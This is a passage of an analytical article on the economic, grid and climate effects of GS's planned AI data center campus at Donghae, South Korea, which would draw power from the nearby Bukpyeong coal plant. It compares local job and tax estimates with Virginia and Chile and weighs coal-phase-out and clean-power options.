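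Kim Byung-kwon, head of the Green Transition Institute, a Korean think tank, doubts that domestic demand can fill the target. Kim told 손 that SK and GS do not own enough GPUs to run centers of this size and will probably lease them to foreign technology companies. GS's reported talks with Anthropic support that view. The campus could still be a good investment with a foreign tenant, and Korea Pro describes data centers as a possible source of export growth. But the tenant's profits and most of its skilled jobs would be outside Korea, so the case for public support would depend more on the regional benefits.

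### What Lee and Woo promise Gangwon

At the groundbreaking, Lee said that Gangwon's labour and resources had laid the foundation of Korean industry and that the province would now become a leading centre for AI, according to 최 (2026), in *李, '亞 최대' GS 동해 AIDC 착공식 참석…“강원, AI 핵심 거점 도약*. Gangwon mined much of the coal that powered Korea's industrialisation, and its mining towns have been losing people since the pits closed. The presidential office called the campus the province's first megaproject and a source of "new growth and vitality", according to The Korea Times. Lee also promised to help small local firms and neighbourhood shops share in the investment, and to strengthen Korean makers of power and cooling equipment, according to 장 (2026), in *李대통령 "AI 경쟁, 총성 없는 전쟁⋯정부 모든 역량 동원"*.

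Governor Woo Sang-ho makes a similar case. The province presents the groundbreaking as the start of its rise as a centre of the AI industry (배, 2026, *동해에 亞 최대 AI 데이터센터 착공…강원도, 인공지능 산업 거점 추진*). GS expects contractors and IT service companies to move to Donghae once the campus is running, and it has set up a council with the city to discuss jobs and business (장).

Investment on this scale is rare in Gangwon, and the government has tried for decades to spread industry beyond the capital region with limited success. The argument that the campus will make Donghae a hub is weaker. A data center can be in Donghae because its users can be anywhere, so the companies that use its computing power don't need to move there. More data centers may follow if KEPCO strengthens the grid, but software companies and research laboratories would need another reason to come.

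### Jobs, compared with completed data centers

GS estimates that building phase one will take a cumulative 70,000 workers, in addition to about 1,000 jobs once the campus is operating. 장 does not explain what "cumulative" means. If it means 70,000 months of work, an average of about 1,900 people would be on site over three years, which is plausible, though large for a city of under 90,000 people. It is very unlikely to mean 70,000 days of work, because wages would then total less than 20 billion won on a 15 trillion won project.

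The estimate for permanent jobs is modest and fits the experience of Virginia, which has about 14 percent of the world's data center capacity. 손 cites an analysis by the American campaign group Food & Water Watch, which opposes many such projects. The group divided investment by the number of permanent jobs:

| Case | Investment per permanent job |
|---|---|
| Phase one, construction only | $11 million |
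| Phase one with chips and other equipment, upper estimate | $45 million |
| Virginia data centers since 1990 | $13 million |
| Virginia data centers, 2020 to 2025 | $54 million |
| Other industries in Virginia | $0.3 million |

GS therefore does not seem to be exaggerating, although its figure of 1,000 jobs includes indirect ones. Data centers accounted for 74,000 jobs in Virginia between 2021 and 2023, according to a 2024 report for the state's legislature. About 59,000 of these were in construction. Of the 15,000 in operation, only about 4,400 were with the data centers themselves. At the same ratio, roughly 290 of GS's 1,000 people would work directly for the campus.

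Evidence from Chile is similar. The technology magazine Rest of World found at most 1,547 full-time workers at 17 data centers, about 90 each, and was told that many were guards and cleaners. Those centers are much smaller than the one GS plans, so the number per site is a poor guide to staffing at Donghae, but the kinds of jobs are probably comparable. The Brookings Institution, an American research institute, concluded in April 2026 that data centers create local jobs, but that simple estimates can overstate the effect threefold by ignoring growth that would have happened anyway.

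A thousand jobs would still be welcome in Donghae, where they might make up about one in every 45 jobs, but they would not reverse the city's decline. Construction will employ more people, but it is due to end in 2029, or about a year later with phase two. Residents were right to ask for firm hiring commitments before the groundbreaking, when GS had the most reason to agree to them.

### Taxes and suppliers

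GS, the city and the province have published no estimate of local tax revenue from the campus. Virginia is a misleading comparison because its counties tax the computers inside data centers every year, which brings Loudoun County hundreds of millions of dollars. Korean property tax covers land and buildings but not servers, so it would not apply to the most expensive part of the campus.

If 5 trillion won of phase one's cost counts as buildings and built-in equipment, the 2.8 percent acquisition tax on new buildings would bring in roughly 140 billion won once, mainly for the province. The city's yearly property tax, at 0.25 percent of 70 percent of the assessed value, would be at most about 9 billion won. Tax relief for companies in industrial complexes could reduce both taxes for the first few years. The city would also receive part of GS AI Infra's local income tax once the company makes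 a profit.

Coal power also brings in some local tax. Korean thermal power stations pay 0.6 won per kilowatt-hour, which the province shares with the host city. Using all of the Bukpyeong plant's idle capacity would yield about 4 billion won a year in tax, so the city has a small financial interest in the plant running more.

Most spending on equipment will go outside Gangwon. GS's named partners, such as LS Electric and POSCO, have their main factories in other provinces, and the GPUs will almost certainly come from abroad. Local firms can supply concrete, earthworks, transport, meals and maintenance. Donghae has one of the country's largest cement works, so much of the concrete could come from nearby. 유 reports that GS hopes to expand the wider industry for power, cooling and servers. That would benefit Korea, but only a small part of that growth is likely to be in Gangwon.

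### Using electricity where it is generated

Korean officials want large electricity users to move closer to power stations rather than have KEPCO build more lines to Seoul. *"산업 입지는 전력이 결정"…AI 시대 '전기국가' 전략 본격화* (류, 2026) describes access to power as the factor that now decides where industry goes.

Donghae fits this principle better than almost any other site. The HVDC line from the east coast costs about 575 billion won per gigawatt of capacity, so 1.2 GW of demand near Seoul would use about 690 billion won worth of the line, and the full campus about 1.4 trillion won. KEPCO is building the line anyway, so locating the campus in Donghae would save money only by delaying or shrinking the next line.

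Building fewer transmission lines would also reduce disputes. A committee of residents from Miryang and Cheongdo, two southern areas with a long history of protests against pylons, calls the present system exploitation of the regions. *이재명정부의 전기본…'졸속'에 '속도전' '일방적 자료'* (정, 2026) reports the committee's claim that the government is forcing through 3,800 km of high-voltage lines across 54 localities for the chip factories at Yongin. The campus avoids that injustice, though Donghae's residents still have to live beside the power station.

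The argument is weaker for phase two. The coast's surplus would cover phase one on average, but by the lower estimate the full campus would need 0.8 GW more than the surplus. Once the HVDC line opens, the capital region could use almost all of the electricity the campus would consume. If the campus used it instead, KEPCO would build less transmission out of Donghae but perhaps more elsewhere, to bring the capital region power from new gas stations or other provinces.

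Even so, the coast would remain a net exporter of electricity without any coal stations. The eight reactors at Uljin would deliver an average of about 7.4 GW after meeting their own needs, and the two due there in 2032 and 2033 would add 2.4 GW. After supplying 1 GW to existing local customers and 2.4 GW to the campus, the coast would have more than 6 GW left to export. This surplus is a better long-term argument for the site than the idle coal plant, because it would keep Donghae a sensible place for a large electricity user after the coal plants close.

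### The date for closing the coal plant

Global Energy Monitor lists the Bukpyeong plant as closing in 2047, but the government wants to end coal power by 2040. According to *석탄발전 60기, 2040년까지 멈출 수 있나* (황, 2026), Korea has 60 coal units with a total capacity of about 39.5 GW. By 2038, 39 of them will have reached their 30-year design life. The other 21, with 19.1 GW, would have to close early to meet the 2040 target.

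Bukpyeong's two units started in 2017, so they must be among the 21 units. At a public debate on 18 September, the ministry and the planning committee presented a proposal to close those units in stages between 2037 and 2039. Under this proposal, the campus could use the plant for eight to ten years after phase one opens, which is shorter than some data center leases.

The same proposal would keep up to ten coal units as an emergency reserve. If Bukpyeong joined the reserve, it would normally stay out of the market, so the campus could not rely on it for everyday supply. Park Si-won, a law professor at Kangwon National University, warned that vague limits on running hours could turn the reserve into a way to delay plant closures.

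The proposal is not yet law, and the government still has to settle compensation for the plant's owners. A long PPA with GS's campus would raise the plant's expected profit, so the owners could ask for more compensation. The ministry could avoid this by approving a transmission-constraint PPA only until 2037.

### Emissions from phase one

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its 2006 guidelines for national inventories, gives 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide for each gigajoule of heat from bituminous coal. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 gigajoules. If the plant turns 40 percent of the heat into electricity for customers, the emissions are:

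94.6 kg × 3.6 ÷ 0.40 = about 850 kg per megawatt-hour

10.5 million megawatt-hours × 0.85 tonnes = 8.9 million tonnes a year

This figure assumes that phase one runs at full draw and gets all its power from coal. The first block would cause about 0.75 million tonnes of emissions. At 70 percent load, phase one would cause 6.3 million tonnes.

The increase in national emissions may be smaller, because it depends on which power stations increase their output to supply the campus. Modelling by the research institute PLANIT for Greenpeace and a coalition of campaign groups implies that Korean gas power emits about 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour, less than half the figure for coal.

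| Situation | Station that runs more | Extra emissions a year, phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Lines from the coast are full | Coal station on the coast | 8.9 million tonnes |
| Lines have room | Mostly gas stations near Seoul | 4.2 million tonnes |
| Same campus built near Seoul | Mostly gas stations near Seoul | 4.2 million tonnes |
| New clean generation built to match the campus hour by hour | None | Close to zero |

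While the lines are full, the site that suits the grid best therefore causes the most emissions. A campus near Seoul would cause less than half as much, if KEPCO could connect it. The HVDC line removes most of this difference. If its first stage opens in December 2027 as planned, the higher emissions will then occur only in hours when the lines are still full. A delay that gives the campus more spare power would also make that power more carbon-intensive.

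Any extra emissions from powering the campus in Korea would count against the country's own target. Supporters could fairly argue that global emissions might be no lower without the project, because the tenant would build the same servers in another country and burn fuel there. Korea also limits power companies' emissions through tradable permits. Under a strict limit, an increase at Bukpyeong would force cuts elsewhere, but permits have been cheap and plentiful for years, so the system offers only weak protection against a rise in total emissions.

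*환경·자원 무한 공급, 3대 메가 프로젝트 '유감'* (정, 2026) reports civic groups' estimate that the first 8.4 GW of data centers would add 85 million tonnes of emissions by 2035. This must be a total over several years, because even running on coal, 8.4 GW of data centers could not cause that much in one year. Spread over 2029 to 2035, it comes to about 12 million tonnes a year. Emissions depend far more on the power source than on the number of servers. Phase one has a seventh of the capacity, but at full draw on coal it would cause three quarters of those annual emissions.

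### What a tenant with climate targets would accept

Many large technology companies have promised to match their yearly electricity use with renewable power. A few aim to match it with carbon-free power in every hour. A tenant at Donghae could pay KEPCO's tariff and meet the yearly promise by buying renewable certificates or contracting for wind power elsewhere in Korea, while the coal plant next door ran as before. Meeting the hourly target would require much more wind, solar and storage, or nuclear power. RE100, a widely used corporate pledge, does not count nuclear power.

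A direct contract with the coal plant would be harder to defend because of the emissions a tenant would have to report. Under the usual accounting rules, a company that buys from KEPCO can report roughly the grid average, about 0.42 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. With a coal contract, it would probably have to report twice that. Such a contract, through a transmission-constraint PPA, may be the cheapest way to buy power for the campus, but it is also the least attractive option for a tenant trying to limit its reported emissions.

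GS has not said what its customers have asked for. If the anchor tenant insists on clean power, GS will have to compete with other companies for contracts with wind or solar farms. If the tenant does not, the government could still attach conditions to its support for the project.

### What could replace the coal

The government's candidates differ greatly in how soon they could help:

| Source | Proposal | Date | Value for Donghae |
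|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Two reactors at Uljin, 2.8 GW | 2032 and 2033 | On the same coast; average output matches the full campus |
| Nuclear | Two more large reactors and a small modular one, in the 11th plan | 2035 to 2038 | Too late for the first leases |
| Offshore wind and other renewables | 220 GW nationwide | 2040 | About 3 GW of offshore wind would match phase one over a year |
| Gas | Replacement of 27 older coal units | By 2036 | Some of it planned nearer to Seoul and Honam |
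| Storage | Pumped hydro in place of 12 coal units; batteries | By 2038 | Moves power between hours but generates none |

The Uljin reactors are the most useful option because they are already in the national plan and close to the campus. However, they would come after phase two, and other customers also want their output. Because the sea floor near Donghae drops away quickly, offshore wind there would probably need floating turbines, which still cost more than fixed ones. The September proposal also mentions converting coal sites to gas, storage or small reactors, but it gives no specific plan for Bukpyeong.

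Gas could arrive sooner than new large reactors, and Kim Sung-whan has called some increase unavoidable. But PLANIT's results show that closing coal plants will not be enough to meet the national climate target if gas replaces them. With all coal plants closed and 20 to 30 GW of extra demand from the megaprojects, the power sector would emit 84 to 90 million tonnes, while the target allows it 56 million, according to 정 (2026), in *우리나라 탄소 감축 빨간불, 이유는*. When the modellers added this demand, they also lifted a limit on how much gas plants could run, so the results do not isolate the effect of the data centers.

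Ha Ji-hyeon, a lawyer at the climate group Solutions for Our Climate, warned in 황's article that new gas-fired power stations might themselves have to close early or need expensive conversion. A gas-fired station at Bukpyeong would still cause about 4.2 million tonnes of emissions a year if it supplied phase one running at full power.

### Where supporters and critics disagree

Supporters can reasonably argue that Korea wants more computing capacity, that Seoul cannot connect it soon, and that Donghae has idle power stations. They can also argue that the coal plant can supply power until the new reactors open, and that the city gains an investor that would not otherwise come. An August editorial in 세계일보, *메가 프로젝트로 전력 수요 급증, 원전 신설 필요* (2026), goes further and calls for new nuclear power stations. It cites a forecast that national electricity consumption will reach 847 to 885 TWh in 2040, compared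 with about 550 TWh today.

Climate groups question that forecast. *가스발전 늘리고, 석탄 유지하고⋯기후부 맞나* (정, 2026) reports that Solutions for Our Climate objects to keeping coal in reserve and adding large new power stations to meet the higher demand. The group's published criticism concerns the national plan and does not single out Donghae. Other critics told 정 that the ministry had relied on companies' own figures and had not released its model or data. Kim Sung-whan largely proved them right in October when he admitted that many projects were not firm. His admission casts more doubt on phase two than on the first block, which is under construction.

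According to 이 (2026), in *김성환 기후부 장관 “AI 시대, 전력수요 3배 가까이 늘 수도”*, the minister, Kim, said in September that rising demand from AI must not become a reason to run coal stations more. Using Bukpyeong's idle capacity for the data center would mean running a coal station more to meet AI demand, which gives critics of the plant their best argument. Supporters can answer that the same coal power would reach Seoul anyway once the HVDC line opens, but there it would mostly replace gas, whereas at Donghae it would meet new demand.

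The local objections on record come mainly from residents and city councillors and concern heat, noise and jobs. A November column in 이 welcomed the prospect of new industry, and its headline urged the city to look beyond expectations to a sustainable future. Air pollution deserves more attention than it has received, because people near the plant would breathe more of its exhaust if it ran at 85 percent of capacity instead of 30. 손 reports a Harvard researcher's estimate that fine dust from one data center in Virginia could cause $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year. That figure does not apply to a Korean coal plant with different filters and neighbours, but the province could commission a similar study before the plant's output rises.

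GS could answer much of the climate objection by publishing a date after which the campus will buy no coal power and signing contracts for new clean generation as each block opens. Those contracts would raise its costs, and the reactors at Uljin cannot sell to it directly under current law. But if the government keeps to its coal phase-out, GS will need a replacement for Bukpyeong by 2037 to 2039 in any case, and wind farms ordered after the campus is full would start supplying power years too late for its first tenants.
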